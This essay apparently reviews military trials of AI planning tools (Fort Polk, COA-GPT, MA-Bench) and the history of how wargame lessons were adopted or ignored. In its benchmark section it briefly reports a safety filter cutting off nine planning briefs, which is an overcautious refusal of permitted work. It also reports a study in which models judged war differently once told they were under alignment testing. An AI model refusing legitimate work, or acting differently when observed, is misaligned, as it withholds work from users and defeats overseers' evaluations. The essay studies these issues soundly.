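The college has since used a model to play the higher headquarters in its capstone exercise (*AI as a Higher Headquarters*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). The Marine Corps and the Army War College have run their own trials. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), which discusses the Marine Corps trial, observes that enthusiasm for generative AI "has outpaced results" in both industry and the military.

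### A brigade with a live opponent

Unlike the staff colleges, the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk has a resident enemy force, known as Geronimo, that fights every visiting brigade. A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division took its AI tools there in April 2026. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, described the results to reporters in June, and the Army published the transcript as Wright's *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (2026).

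Bell said that brigades usually publish their defence orders at about the time Geronimo sends out its reconnaissance. His brigade finished its order 72 hours ahead of that, so the battalions had time to put in all their planned obstacles and rehearse. His staff spent a little over four hours on an average wargame, a step that observers often see division staffs skip. The defence held against three chemical attacks and an attempted breach with robots.

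The results are encouraging, but the brigade had changed much more than its planning software. It brought over 500 drones and new electronic warfare equipment. Geronimo never found its command posts, so the staff could plan without interruption. The brigade had also spent a year working AI into its planning. Any of these could explain part of the result. The timings may also be approximate, since Bell said the brigade could send out a warning order in under half an hour, while his three captains, writing for the Modern War Institute, said within an hour.

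Bell and the captains give different reasons for not using AI to develop courses of action. Bell says language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". The captains object mainly because they think the commander and staff should have the authority to judge the enemy and decide what risk to accept, which is part of developing a course of action. A better model could resolve Bell's technical objection, but not the captains' objection.

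Neither account describes a test. The captains say the plans officer never asked the AI for a COA, so the rotation couldn't show whether it would have produced good ones. The headline of Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) therefore overstates what the trial showed. Bell may well be right about the models of the time, and he may have seen poor results during the year of preparation. The staff college's experience also supports his view, since officers in the November wargame had to add a lettered and numbered grid to help the model keep track of positions.

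The rotation gives stronger evidence about errors. Besides the faulty travel times, the captains found wrong unit names, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that units use to coordinate their movement) and plausible control measures that were not in the original order. One rotation is enough to show that such errors happen, but not how often, because the captains give no count and officers can only report the errors they noticed.

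### COA-GPT

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the Army Research Laboratory had already tested a language model on the task that Bell's staff kept for itself. They gave a version of GPT-4 excerpts from doctrine and had it plan a river crossing in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross the bridges, defeat 17 enemy units and seize an objective. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit that died or retreated back across a bridge.

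COA-GPT wrote a plan in seconds, and its best version scored 3.4% below a human expert. The expert had the advantage of being able to redirect units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start. The researchers suggest that this limit is also why COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods they compared.

Several features of the design weaken the result. The enemy's ground units moved to fixed defensive positions, and its aviation flew a fixed patrol. The 50 simulations of each version were five plans run ten times each in a game with little randomness, so the sample is closer to five than to 50.

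The researchers also improved the plans with two scripted comments, so a person had supplied much of the final plan. One comment told the system to send only the scout unit to a particular bridge and to split the other ground units into two groups to advance on the enemy's artillery.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, compares COA-GPT's scoring with the body counts American commanders used to measure progress in Vietnam. A plan that goes round the enemy might score worse than one that destroys more units but suffers heavier losses. He also objects that the system has every unit's position, which no commander has. He warns of "tactical overfitting", in which plans work perfectly in simulation but fail in the real world.

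The comparison with Vietnam fits only partly, since units there exaggerated their counts to please their superiors, while a simulator counts correctly. But Gallitelli's main point stands, because a correct count of the wrong thing is a poor measure of a plan. He still values the tool's ability to produce dozens of options when a staff has time for two or three. Goecks and Waytowich themselves list a more realistic enemy as future work. Their model dates from 2023, so the trial is now mostly useful as a lesson in design.

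### Larger studies of models as planners and players

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of current models on military planning. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, an AI vendor. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements in total for a good mission analysis. Twenty models then wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, and another model graded the briefs.

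The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, briefs included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that needed several documents and 33% of those that the model had to infer. The models did best on constraints, at 72%, and worst on identifying the information the commander would need for later decisions, at 31%. They scored higher without the word limit, but the limit doesn't explain this pattern, because briefs that never reached it were weak on the same steps. A safety filter cut off nine briefs by Claude Fable 5.1, which would be a serious fault in a wartime planning tool.

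About six in ten of the failures were omissions. In one case, the brief reduced seven partner governments named in the documents to "willing regional partners". Omissions are hard to catch with the kind of checking that the section chiefs did at Fort Polk. An officer can spot an inverted phase line by reading the draft, but finding a missing task requires going back to the original order, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

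MA-Bench avoids the staff college's mistake of treating a human brief as perfect, but it has no human briefs to compare against. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that writing one would take a planning team a week or more. Without them, nobody knows whether 62% is better or worse than a good staff would score. Four qualified planners graded a sample of the items and often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. If experts differ this much over single pass-or-fail items, one instructor's overall score for a brief can't be very reliable.

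Other studies put models in the role of a player or a national leader. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play 21 simulated nuclear crises over 329 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against the other models when there was no deadline and a third of them when there was one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Each model played only twelve games against the others, and the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines, so the exact percentages mean little. But the reversal is large enough to suggest a staff shouldn't assume a model will play the enemy the same way in every scenario. No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, so a staff that used such a model as the enemy might never practise against one that pulls back.

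Small changes in a prompt can matter as much as the scenario. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war in 32 scenarios, with ten repetitions. For half of the 12,800 judgements, the prompt began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values." This sentence lowered average willingness from about 21 to 7 on a 100-point scale. Without it, the chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the models, but with it, civilian casualties came first for 12. The task was far simpler than staff planning, but it shows that a model's behaviour in an announced test may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

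Average scores can also be misleading. In *WGSR-Bench* (2025), an agent based on a language model had average win rates between 5% and 65%, depending on the scenario. In one scenario, it averaged 50% by winning every game against one of the two standard opponents and losing every game against the other.

Few of these studies include human players. *Not Yet* (2026) does, using Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields. People beat the models' strategies, which tended to cluster around obvious number patterns. This is a sensible reason to keep people playing the enemy, although dividing numbers is only a small part of fighting a battle.

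### A better trial

The staff college could run a much stronger trial at fairly low cost, because it already has several groups of students planning the same exercise. It could give AI agents to half the groups at random and record how long everyone takes, including time spent checking.

The scorers should come from another school and not know which briefs involved AI. Smooth prose or a missing map could give the source away, so someone would first have to put all the briefs into the same format. Several planners would then score each brief against a list of requirements written beforehand, as in MA-Bench, and add an overall judgement. Using the same list for every brief would allow the AI-assisted groups to score higher than the others and show the Army how well a human staff scores.

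Organisers should have an AI umpire rule on the same turn at least ten times before they change the inputs. If friendly strength ranges from 70% to 80% across those runs, a result of 70% after the change is within the umpire's normal variation, but 55% probably reflects the new inputs. Organisers could then check accuracy by giving the model the starting positions and orders from a past battle at a training centre and comparing its predicted losses with the recorded ones. Training battles differ from war, but their results don't depend on the model. In the wargame itself, experienced officers should play the enemy and be free to exploit anything the staff overlooked, such as a river crossing.

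The organisers should also publish their failures, including abandoned prompts and discarded runs. They could plant errors in the drafts to learn which ones officers miss. If officers caught nine out of ten wrong phase lines but only half of the missing tasks, a brigade would know that someone still has to read the whole order.

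## Past wargames whose lessons were adopted, ignored or overruled

If a staff college planted errors in AI drafts and recorded that officers missed half of the omitted tasks, it would have a lesson identified. It would have a lesson learned only when practice changed as a result, for instance when brigades started making an officer reread the whole order. The foreword to NATO's handbook on lessons learned likewise says that until something changes, people have "merely identified" an area where their organisation could do better. Under the procedure in NATO's *Lessons Learned*, one body makes the change and validates the results as required. The authority that assigned the task then changes the lesson's status from identified to learned.

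When armed forces change their practice after a trial, the trial may not have caused the change, and its lesson may not have been correct. AI planning tools are too new to provide good evidence on either question, but armed forces have played wargames for more than a century. In three well-known cases, a navy or an army changed how it fought after a series of games or field trials. In three others, people remember the game as a warning that commanders ignored or overruled. Later accounts have embellished both sets of stories.

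### The US Navy between the world wars

In the 1920s and 1930s, the US Naval War College taught mainly through wargames. According to a Hoover Institution essay, students finished the year by playing a "Big Game" that lasted about a month, and in most years they fought some or all of the expected war with Japan. The Navy also held 21 large exercises at sea, called the Fleet Problems. The Tides of History's *Book Review To Train the Fleet for War by Albert Nofi* (2020) says that the Navy used them to train the fleet and its commanders and to study war plans and doctrine.

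CIMSEC, an online forum on maritime security, reports that the exercises showed older submarines could not keep up with the battleships, so the Navy developed bigger and faster submarines. The exercises also revealed a need for supply ships that could make at least twelve knots. In 1924, crews first resupplied ships side by side while under way. In the 1930s, the Navy found that aircraft carriers did better when they operated apart from the main fleet.

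The U.S. Naval Institute's *Interwar Naval Experimentation Offers Lessons Today* describes a three-way relationship between the fleet, the naval staff in Washington and the Naval War College. The naval staff used exercise results to set research and development priorities, then shared its conclusions with the college. Another Hoover Institution essay explains that college staff umpired the Fleet Problems, served on the war planning staff and wrote reports for the General Board, which advised on fleet design. Walker Mills points out that the college could keep testing ideas between exercises by using games, at much lower cost.

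By 1939, more than 90% of the Navy's admirals had studied at the college. This figure doesn't show how much the teaching helped, because there were hardly any admirals from outside the college to compare them with.

The best-known evidence for the games is a remark by Chester Nimitz, who attended the college in 1922–23 and commanded the Pacific Fleet in the war. He said that nothing in the Pacific had been a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. Sea History (2020) notes that he was playing to his audience in a 1960 speech at the college. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Recapturing the Interwar Navy's Strategic Magic* lists some major departures from the plan the games produced: unrestricted submarine warfare, carrier task forces and the atomic bomb. CIMSEC, however, credits the Fleet Problems with developing carrier task forces. Both accounts may be right if the fleet discovered at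 sea what the games in Newport had missed.

### Convoy escorts in Liverpool

In January 1942, the Royal Navy set up the Western Approaches Tactical Unit (WATU) in Liverpool, at the headquarters that protected Atlantic convoys from German submarines. Captain Gilbert Roberts and a staff drawn largely from the Women's Royal Naval Service played out attacks on convoys, using the floor as a board. *The Wargame That Revealed a Nazi U-Boat Tactic* (Parkin, 2020) retells the popular account, in which the game revealed how the submarines attacked. WATU's best-known product was a manoeuvre called Raspberry, in which escorts all round the convoy turned inward and searched with sonar.

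Carlson (2025) disputes much of this story in *Western Approaches Tactical Unit*. He traces it to one source, the unpublished memoirs that Roberts wrote more than twenty years later, in poor health. When Carlson compared the published manoeuvres, he found that Raspberry was essentially a modified Buttercup, which an experienced escort commander, Frederic Walker, had already devised. Other WATU tactics also adapted British, Canadian or American ideas. Carlson says civilian engineers in another department developed the countermeasure to Germany's acoustic torpedo, which Roberts claimed to have created in less than a day.

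Historians still disagree about parts of this account. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, credit WATU with creating highly effective tactics, but rely largely on the two books that Carlson says come from the memoirs for this claim. They also write that some German captains slipped inside a convoy and let it pass over them, roughly as Roberts assumed. Carlson says German records contradict Roberts's assumptions. Raspberry may have been useful even if Roberts was wrong, because it sent escorts to search the whole perimeter.

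The training is much less open to dispute. About 5,000 officers took WATU's course of lectures and games between March 1942 and July 1945. Most escort commanders were reservists or came from other navies, and had no formal education in hunting submarines, so WATU broke the new tactics into pieces that tired officers could learn in a week. The Navy printed the manoeuvres in its Atlantic Convoy Instructions, and Roberts said they reached the ships. A commander who wrote a biography of Walker in 1948 also recalled that the school had passed its operations on "as drills to us at sea".

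This was a lesson learned by NATO's definition, and it was adopted quickly. Roberts presented Raspberry to his superior in early April 1942, and escorts seem to have first used it in May. Nobody can isolate how much one school contributed to winning the campaign. The Allies sank 42 German submarines in May 1943, but Lloyd and colleagues attribute the victory to years of growth in escort numbers, weapons, sensors, air cover and training.

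British researchers worried that German submarines would start firing long-range salvos at whole convoys from outside the escort screen, instead of slipping inside it to attack single ships. Lloyd and colleagues simulated this tactic on a computer and concluded that it would have greatly increased Allied losses. The Germans never adopted it, partly because they had no comparable research effort and partly because their propaganda celebrated the lone ace.

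### The airmobile division

In 1962, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the Army was too cautious about helicopters. According to the wiki article *Howze Board*, he ordered the Army to set up a board that would ignore past policies, named the people he wanted on it and asked for field tests. A fuller copy of *Howze Board* reports that the board combined wargames with trials by troops and 150 aircraft, 125 of them helicopters.

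The Tactical Mobility Requirements Board released its findings on 20 August 1962. They drew on computer wargames, according to Albertson's *11th Air Assault Division (Test)*. The board recommended a new kind of division that would move and fight by helicopter. It also recommended a brigade of 316 aircraft, including 144 attack helicopters, for screening, scouting and delaying an enemy, according to Citizendium's *Tactical Mobility Requirements Board*.

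The Army then gave the idea its own test division, which wargamers rarely get. It activated the 11th Air Assault Division (Test) in February 1963 and started with small units. Army Aviation magazine notes that Lieutenant Colonel J.J. Hennessey, who commanded one early battalion, had already taken part in the board's tests. The trials grew until the whole division faced the 82nd Airborne Division in the exercise Air Assault II. Graves's *Transforming the Force* traces how air assault doctrine, tactics and procedures developed over these two years. In 1965, the Army turned the test division into the 1st Cavalry Division (Airmobile), which went to Vietnam and fought in the Ia Drang valley that November.

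Of the six, this is the clearest example of a lesson learned, because the Army changed its organisation, equipment and methods together, and the change lasted. The 101st Airborne Division, whose brigade took AI tools to Fort Polk, is still an air assault division. The idea predated the board. *The 1962 Howze Board and Army Combat Developments* (Stockfisch, 1994) traces its development back to the artillery's Piper Cub light aircraft in 1942.

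The Army had a stake in the outcome of its own tests. A colonel in the test division warned that if it failed, "we will go back to flying Piper Cubs". The Air Force, which had long quarrelled with the Army over aviation, was running its own trials in Florida with a regular infantry division. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote in 1964 that the two sets of tests could have a lasting influence. The rivalry gave the Pentagon an alternative to compare, but it also gave each service a reason to present its own results favourably. The board's main wargame scenario was a conventional war against the Soviets, so success in it was weak evidence about Vietnam.

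### The game before Midway

The US Navy history page *Battle of Midway*, from the Naval History and Heritage Command, gives the usual version of the Japanese case. In a wargame before the June 1942 battle, a Japanese officer playing the American side did exactly what Nimitz later did. The umpire ruled his actions impossible and returned the sunken Japanese ships to the game.

*You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), by the curator of the Naval War College Museum, gives a more complicated account. Admiral Yamamoto held the game aboard the battleship Yamato from 1 to 4 May, with his chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki, as chief umpire. The officer playing the Americans sent land-based bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers, and the dice gave nine hits, enough to sink two of them, Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki cut the nine hits to three, which saved Akagi. Kaga still counted as sunk, but it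 was back in play for the next game in the series.

The story is so popular because American aircraft did destroy both ships in the real battle, but those aircraft were carrier dive bombers. The land-based B-17s attacking from Midway dropped dozens of bombs and hit nothing, because high-altitude bombers could not hit a ship turning at speed. Ugaki's ruling on the bombers was therefore realistic. If he had let the dice roll stand, his officers might have wrongly learned that high-level bombers were the danger.

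No records of the game survive, and the story depends on one witness, the pilot Mitsuo Fuchida, whose book contains several known errors about the battle. There is therefore no proof that anyone wrote down a lesson that Ugaki then ignored.

If Fuchida's account is broadly right, though, the stronger criticism is of the game as a whole. He recalled that few players had time to study the plan, that every operation from Midway to Hawaii went smoothly in the game, and that Ugaki often set aside the umpires' rulings. A staff that plays this way will learn very little about its plan, even if each ruling is defensible. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* adds that Japanese games between the wars had become deterministic, with officers treating what happened in the game as evidence. The Japanese navy had some reason for this confidence, since its leaders credited wargames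 with helping them beat Russia in 1904–05.

### The Sigma games on Vietnam

From 6 to 9 April 1964, the Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran a game on the strategies officials were proposing for Vietnam. The archive entry for the agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* lists three teams of about 15 players each and "free adjudication", meaning controllers decided the results by judgement instead of fixed rules.

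The strategies did badly. The game's director, quoted in War on the Rocks, thought North Vietnam could probably absorb any amount of punishment from air and commando raids and keep up its pressure on the South. He was writing about raids that South Vietnam could carry out at the time, not the much larger American bombing campaign. The final report also warned that the strategy would need strong support from Congress and the American public.

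A second game followed in late summer, a few months before the United States began sustained bombing. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reported on it for newspaper readers two decades later. Participants in the Sigma series included National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy, General Earle Wheeler, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Air Force General Curtis LeMay. According to a Hoover Institution page, there is "little evidence" that the games influenced American policy.

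Another Hoover Institution page says the games accurately predicted the dates when the bombing would start and Marines would land at Da Nang. The warnings about bombing and public opinion are better evidence of foresight than these dates. The games were meant to test strategies already under discussion, so a game that followed those strategies could easily resemble the real events, and a matching date might be luck.

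"Ignored" may also be the wrong word, because officials could have considered the result and rejected it. Free adjudication made the result easy to reject, because a general who believed in bombing could reply that it had failed only because the controllers thought it would. Later games did not settle the argument. The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma II-65 Final Report* covers a week of play in July 1965 by officers from lieutenant colonel to major general, along with their civilian counterparts, after which senior people discussed a video summary. In 1966, players and controllers were still arguing about how bombing could bring North Vietnam to a truce.

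### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, US Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways for the military services to operate together, ran what was then the largest joint experiment in American history. It involved 13,500 personnel and cost $250 million. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* says the experiment was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly. Two important ideas supported this concept. Effects-based operations would combine military, diplomatic and economic pressure to change an enemy's behaviour, and operational net assessment would pool intelligence about the enemy to predict its reactions.

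Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the commander of a renegade force on the Persian Gulf. The American side, Blue, sent an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper read the deadline as the date of an American attack and struck first, with missiles launched from land, sea and air. In the simulation, the strike sank much of the American fleet. OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail* puts the loss at 16 ships, though accounts vary.

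The controllers then restored most of the fleet. Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) says they counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or amphibious ship. A retired naval officer with thirty years' experience had judged the losses far heavier. According to Van Riper, the controllers set the losses by working backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue.

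General William Kernan, who led the command, defended the event at a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He agreed that the fleet had been sunk, but said faults in the simulation had made it too easy to sink. Real ships taking part off the American coast had to stay in set lanes. The simulation copied their positions, which put the fleet just off the enemy's shore instead of over the horizon. The ships' simulated defences had also started firing at civilian traffic, so the controllers had switched some of them off.

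The two faults Kernan described are a serious objection to the popular claim that the game proved a weak enemy could sink an American fleet. Van Riper's naval expert did redo his count after finding that Blue's missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, and he took only one ship off the list. But that correction dealt with a different fault.

The attack still taught the organisers that the net assessment had failed to warn Blue's staff, a lesson that did not depend on the missile model. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, accepted that failure and said he could see the strike coming while Blue's staff had "absolutely no idea". Van Riper's report quotes an intelligence summary from before the attack, which noted that the enemy seemed to be training to hit an important American ship from the sea and the air almost simultaneously.

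Restarting the game was reasonable, because thousands of troops were waiting to take part and stopping on the fourth day would have left everything planned for later untested. Van Riper's more serious complaint was about how the game was controlled after the restart. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed him and gave instructions directly to his chief of staff. Controllers told the enemy's air-defence units which radars to turn on so that Blue could strike them, and planned to turn off others if the strikes did not clear the way for an airborne landing. When Blue could not gather enough strength to attack four islands, the controllers had the defenders of two surrender. When Blue could not find the enemy commander, they scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

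Kernan answered that the command had to fit a live exercise into the experiment, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. In a real war, commanders would have waited for missing intelligence or for a chemical cloud to clear, but the exercise left no time for that. He also said that winning was never the purpose of some scenes. In one raid, the organisers forced the situation on Blue to test whether it could gather intelligence and plan quickly.

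A script is acceptable for that narrow question, because timing a staff as it plans a raid requires giving it a raid to plan. But a script cannot show whether the plan would beat an enemy who is trying to win, and anyone assessing rapid decisive operations would want to know that. The enemy had stopped reacting, in the terms Kass uses in the section "What makes a military AI trial an experiment".

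The organisers' explanations do not always match. Van Riper asked to use nerve gas if Blue invaded. He says the exercise director refused because this did not suit the character he was playing, and Cash gave the same reason. Kernan told reporters there was no time to deal with contaminated landing areas. Both reasons could be true, but Van Riper says the character he was given was clearly willing to use chemical weapons.

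Van Riper's own report is more careful than popular accounts, which tend to treat the whole event as rigged. He graded each problem by its effect on the evidence. He thought the biased news coverage in the game and three changes to the night-time rules in three days did little harm, but he judged the cumulative scripting very significant. Kernan put forward only two of the four main concepts, a standing headquarters element and a group to coordinate with civilian agencies. He said the other two, effects-based operations and net assessment, were not ready.

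The formal process for adopting results was slow. Changes recommended by Joint Forces Command needed review by a council of senior officers from the services and approval by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. GAO's *Military Transformation* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, found that none of the command's recommendations had completed this process in nearly four years. Confusion over a new requirement for costs and timelines had delayed three of them for almost a year. Informal adoption was faster. Kernan said that General Tommy Franks, then running the war in Afghanistan, was already fitting his aircraft with a $500,000 planning system from the experiment. Nextgov's *Millennium Challenge IDs systems* (2002) reports that several items went forward for "immediate investment".

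Van Riper's report went to the command it criticised. He had classified it as secret, and the public could not read any of it for more than twenty years. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a researcher requested it in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it eleven years later, after five agencies had reviewed it. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, write that the credibility of the command, which no longer exists, never recovered. Anderson had served on Van Riper's team, so he is not a neutral judge.

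Kernan had predicted that effects-based operations would become the basis of American joint doctrine. In August 2008, General James Mattis, by then head of the same command, ordered it to stop using or teaching both effects-based operations and net assessment, as Ann Roosevelt reported in Defense Daily. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* says he found the principles "fundamentally flawed". None of these accounts shows that Millennium Challenge led to the order, so the order isn't evidence that the command had adopted Van Riper's lesson. The order also had limited reach because the Air Force writes its own doctrine, and by 2013 it was preparing a new document that strongly supported an effects-based approach, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

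### What helped lessons to spread

| Case | Repetition | Players and command | Who controlled the practice | Who judged | The sponsor's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1920s–30s | Yearly games, 21 Fleet Problems | Most later admirals had played | The Navy | College staff, for the Fleet Problems | Sure of the enemy, less sure of the method |
| WATU | Weekly courses for three years | Players went back to their escorts | The Royal Navy | Roberts, who taught the tactics | Urgently wanted better tactics |
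| Airmobile division | Over two years of tests | Some testers led units in the next stage | The Army, under McNamara | Mainly the Army, with a rival Air Force trial | Wanted more use of helicopters |
| Midway | One four-day session | Players already held command | The Combined Fleet | Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff | Committed to the plan |
| Sigma | Several games over three years | Some players already advised the president | The president and his advisers | Controllers, by judgement | Already considering escalation |
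| Millennium Challenge | One main event after smaller ones | Blue's commander led a real corps | The services and the chairman | The command that wrote the concepts | Confident in the concepts |

Neither repeating a game nor having powerful players guarantees that its lessons will be adopted. Repetition seems useful because a navy that plays every year can correct last year's mistake, but the Pentagon also repeated the Sigma games, and the bombing went ahead. The players aboard Yamato were officers about to fight the battle, and the Sigma players included Bundy, Wheeler and LeMay, who were among the most senior officials in Washington.

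Whether a wargame's lessons are adopted may depend more on the size of the change they require than on the rank of the players. An escort captain who learned Raspberry could use it on his next voyage, and he lost nothing by giving up his old drill. To act on Sigma, the president's advisers would have had to abandon a strategy without having a better one. They learned from the games what might fail, which is harder to put into practice than a drill.

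Control over doctrine also speeds adoption. The Royal Navy could print a manoeuvre in its convoy instructions and teach it the same month. Joint Forces Command had to persuade the Joint Staff, the services and a council before the chairman could approve anything. That route gives more people the chance to catch a mistake, but a missing cost estimate can delay a good idea for a year.

Independent judges do not seem to have been necessary for a wargame's lessons to be adopted. Roberts ran the games, judged them and taught the results, and thousands of officers learned his drills. Ugaki had much the same roles and suppressed a result. Independent judging makes a lesson more likely to be true, but a navy or army may adopt or reject it for quite different reasons.

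The sponsor's wishes best fit the pattern of which lessons were adopted. McNamara wanted helicopters and got a helicopter division. Yamamoto's staff wanted to attack Midway and went ahead despite an unfavorable dice roll in their wargame. If this is the main cause, trials mostly change practice when they confirm what powerful people already want. The US Navy between the wars is a partial exception, because its planners knew which enemy they expected to fight but were willing to change their fleet.

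These cases can't prove what causes a wargame's lessons to be adopted, because they are famous for how they ended. Suppose that 60% of all military wargames were part of a series and that this had no effect on adoption. Three adopted cases picked at random would then all be part of a series about 22% of the time. With five such features, equally common and independent of each other, the chance that at least one would appear in all three cases is about 70%. Anyone who compares a handful of famous games is therefore likely to find some impressive pattern by chance.

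For a fairer test, a historian could list every recommendation from the 21 Fleet Problems, including the dull and forgotten ones, without first checking what became of them. Someone else could then record which ones the Navy adopted, and the historian could look for differences between those and the rest. The forgotten recommendations would be the most valuable part of the list, because few books cover games that changed nothing.

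### False lessons

A force can also learn something untrue from a wargame. Carlson gives a possible example from WATU. In a famous episode, Admiral Max Horton, who took over the Western Approaches command, played a submarine captain and lost five times in a row to a young woman on Roberts's staff. Carlson thinks Roberts, as adjudicator, skewed the results, and Horton's biographer tells the story differently. If Carlson is right, Horton became more confident in a search method than the game justified, though the method may still have been sound.

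The drill against the acoustic torpedo, which did not come from WATU, shows why the explanation matters as well as the result. An escort turned aside from the torpedo's likely path and slowed to seven or eight knots. The British believed the torpedo detected sound through a single forward beam, so turning away seemed important. It actually had two beams, and Carlson argues that the drill worked mainly because a slower propeller made less of the noise the torpedo followed. A captain who trusted the official explanation might have turned without slowing down, and lost most of his protection.

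Several false lessons could be drawn from Millennium Challenge. Blue's ships fired 117 missiles at incoming ballistic missiles, but the scenario was set in 2007 and the first 50 missiles that could hit such targets were not due until 2008. Even if those had arrived early, Blue would have been 67 short. Van Riper wrote that "absolutely no conclusions should be drawn" from Blue's success in missile defence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* (2002) also quotes the general who led the experiment's air forces on the major success of his stealth aircraft against advanced air defences. Some of that success may have been real, but controllers had been telling enemy radar crews when to switch on.

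If the Air Force had bought aircraft or rewritten a manual because of that result, practice would have changed and someone could have marked the lesson as learned. NATO's procedure partly guards against this, because the body that makes the change is supposed to validate the results as required. The Royal Navy went further with Raspberry. It sent the manoeuvre to sea within weeks, kept comparing it with other ideas, and in May 1943 replaced it with one that returned to searching by eye first, as Walker's Buttercup had.

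## How a finding becomes doctrine

In 1942, the Royal Navy took only weeks to turn a manoeuvre from a wargame in Liverpool into a drill at sea. An American brigade that worked out a good drill for checking AI-written orders would probably wait much longer to see it adopted, because the drill would have to pass through a lessons database, an analysis centre, a team of writers and a review by the rest of the force. The rules for this process set many deadlines but include very little about what counts as good evidence.

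### Doctrine, policy and concepts

Suppose the brigade finds that its staff misses fewer tasks when an officer compares the AI's task list with the original order, line by line. If this became doctrine, every staff would have approved advice to make the comparison, which a commander could set aside for a good reason. The TTPs below it would cover details, such as which officer makes the comparison and how long it should take. Policy is stricter. For example, if policy bans typing a classified order into an unclassified portal, an officer who does so can't defend it as a matter of judgement.

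A concept describes how a force might fight in future. Army Futures Command, for example, meant one of its concepts to guide experiments and force development. A concept could propose that brigades in 2035 plan with teams of AI agents, even though nobody knows yet whether that would work. Doctrine writers have less freedom, because under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025), joint doctrine rests on existing capabilities and reflects best practices, professional advice and validated lessons.

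Senior officers also issue their own guidance in letters, speeches and memoranda. This guidance carries weight because of who issued it, whether or not anyone has tried the idea.

A concept can later become doctrine. In late 2018, multidomain operations, which combine action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, were still a concept. *The Army's updated warfighting concept will drive its formations, planning and experimentation* (Army Times, 2018) reported that the Army wanted the concept to shape experiments. It became doctrine almost four years later, when the Army released a new edition of its main operations manual, FM 3-0 (Stenson, 2022, *U.S. Army Training and Doctrine Command announces release of new Army capstone*). The Army still called it an "operational concept" after that, so the label doesn't always show whether an idea is doctrine.

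### How the Army collects lessons

The U.S. Army's *AR 11-33 Army Lessons Learned Program* (2022) sets out the first steps for operations, training, wargames and experiments. After an event, a unit writes a report on what went well and badly, and files it in the Joint Lessons Learned Information System, a shared database. In 2018, however, the Army stopped requiring brigades and smaller units to take part. Most large commands only have to "encourage" their units to file within 90 days.

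Under these rules, the brigade that took AI tools to Fort Polk had no standing duty to report what it learned, although the Army staff could have ordered it to. Three of its captains chose to write an article for the Modern War Institute, but the Army can't count on officers in every brigade to do the same.

Voluntary reporting can also distort the evidence. Suppose thirty brigades try an AI tool and it helps half of them. If 80% of the satisfied brigades file a report and only 20% of the others do, the database will hold twelve positive reports and three negative ones. An analyst would conclude that the tool helped four out of five brigades.

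The rules for experiments are stricter. Army Futures Command had to make its organisations file a report within 90 days of any experiment or test. The Army has since reorganised, and in October 2026 it renamed its Futures and Concepts Command "U.S. Army Futures and Autonomous Systems" (Sampson, 2026, *LaNeve to industry*). The rule may not cover a trial that a brigade runs for itself during an exercise.

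The Center for Army Lessons Learned at Fort Leavenworth does the analysis. It looks for root causes and trends, and can send teams to watch large exercises. Commands propose topics for its yearly plan by 31 December, a general approves a list around mid-February, and the Army staff publishes the plan by 1 August for the fiscal year that starts in October. If a command proposed "errors in AI-drafted orders" in December 2026, planned collection would begin in October 2027. The Army's secretary or chief of staff can order a special collection sooner. The 2022 regulation also required Forces Command, then responsible for most combat units in the United States, to send the centre a summary of lessons from the training centres twice a year. In December 2025, the Army merged that command into its new Western Hemisphere Command. If the new command has taken over the duty, the errors at Fort Polk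 could reach the centre through those summaries.

A lesson that affects the whole Army goes to a forum with three levels: a working group of staff officers, a council of colonels and a committee of generals. The forum can agree that a problem needs fixing, but someone else has to rewrite the manual. The director of the Center for Army Lessons Learned must set up procedures so that lessons inform doctrine, but this duty doesn't oblige doctrine writers to use them. To speed up the handover, the center has a dashboard called Quick-Fire, which sends observations from exercises and experiments to the Army's schools and shows them alongside current manuals.

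### Who writes the manuals

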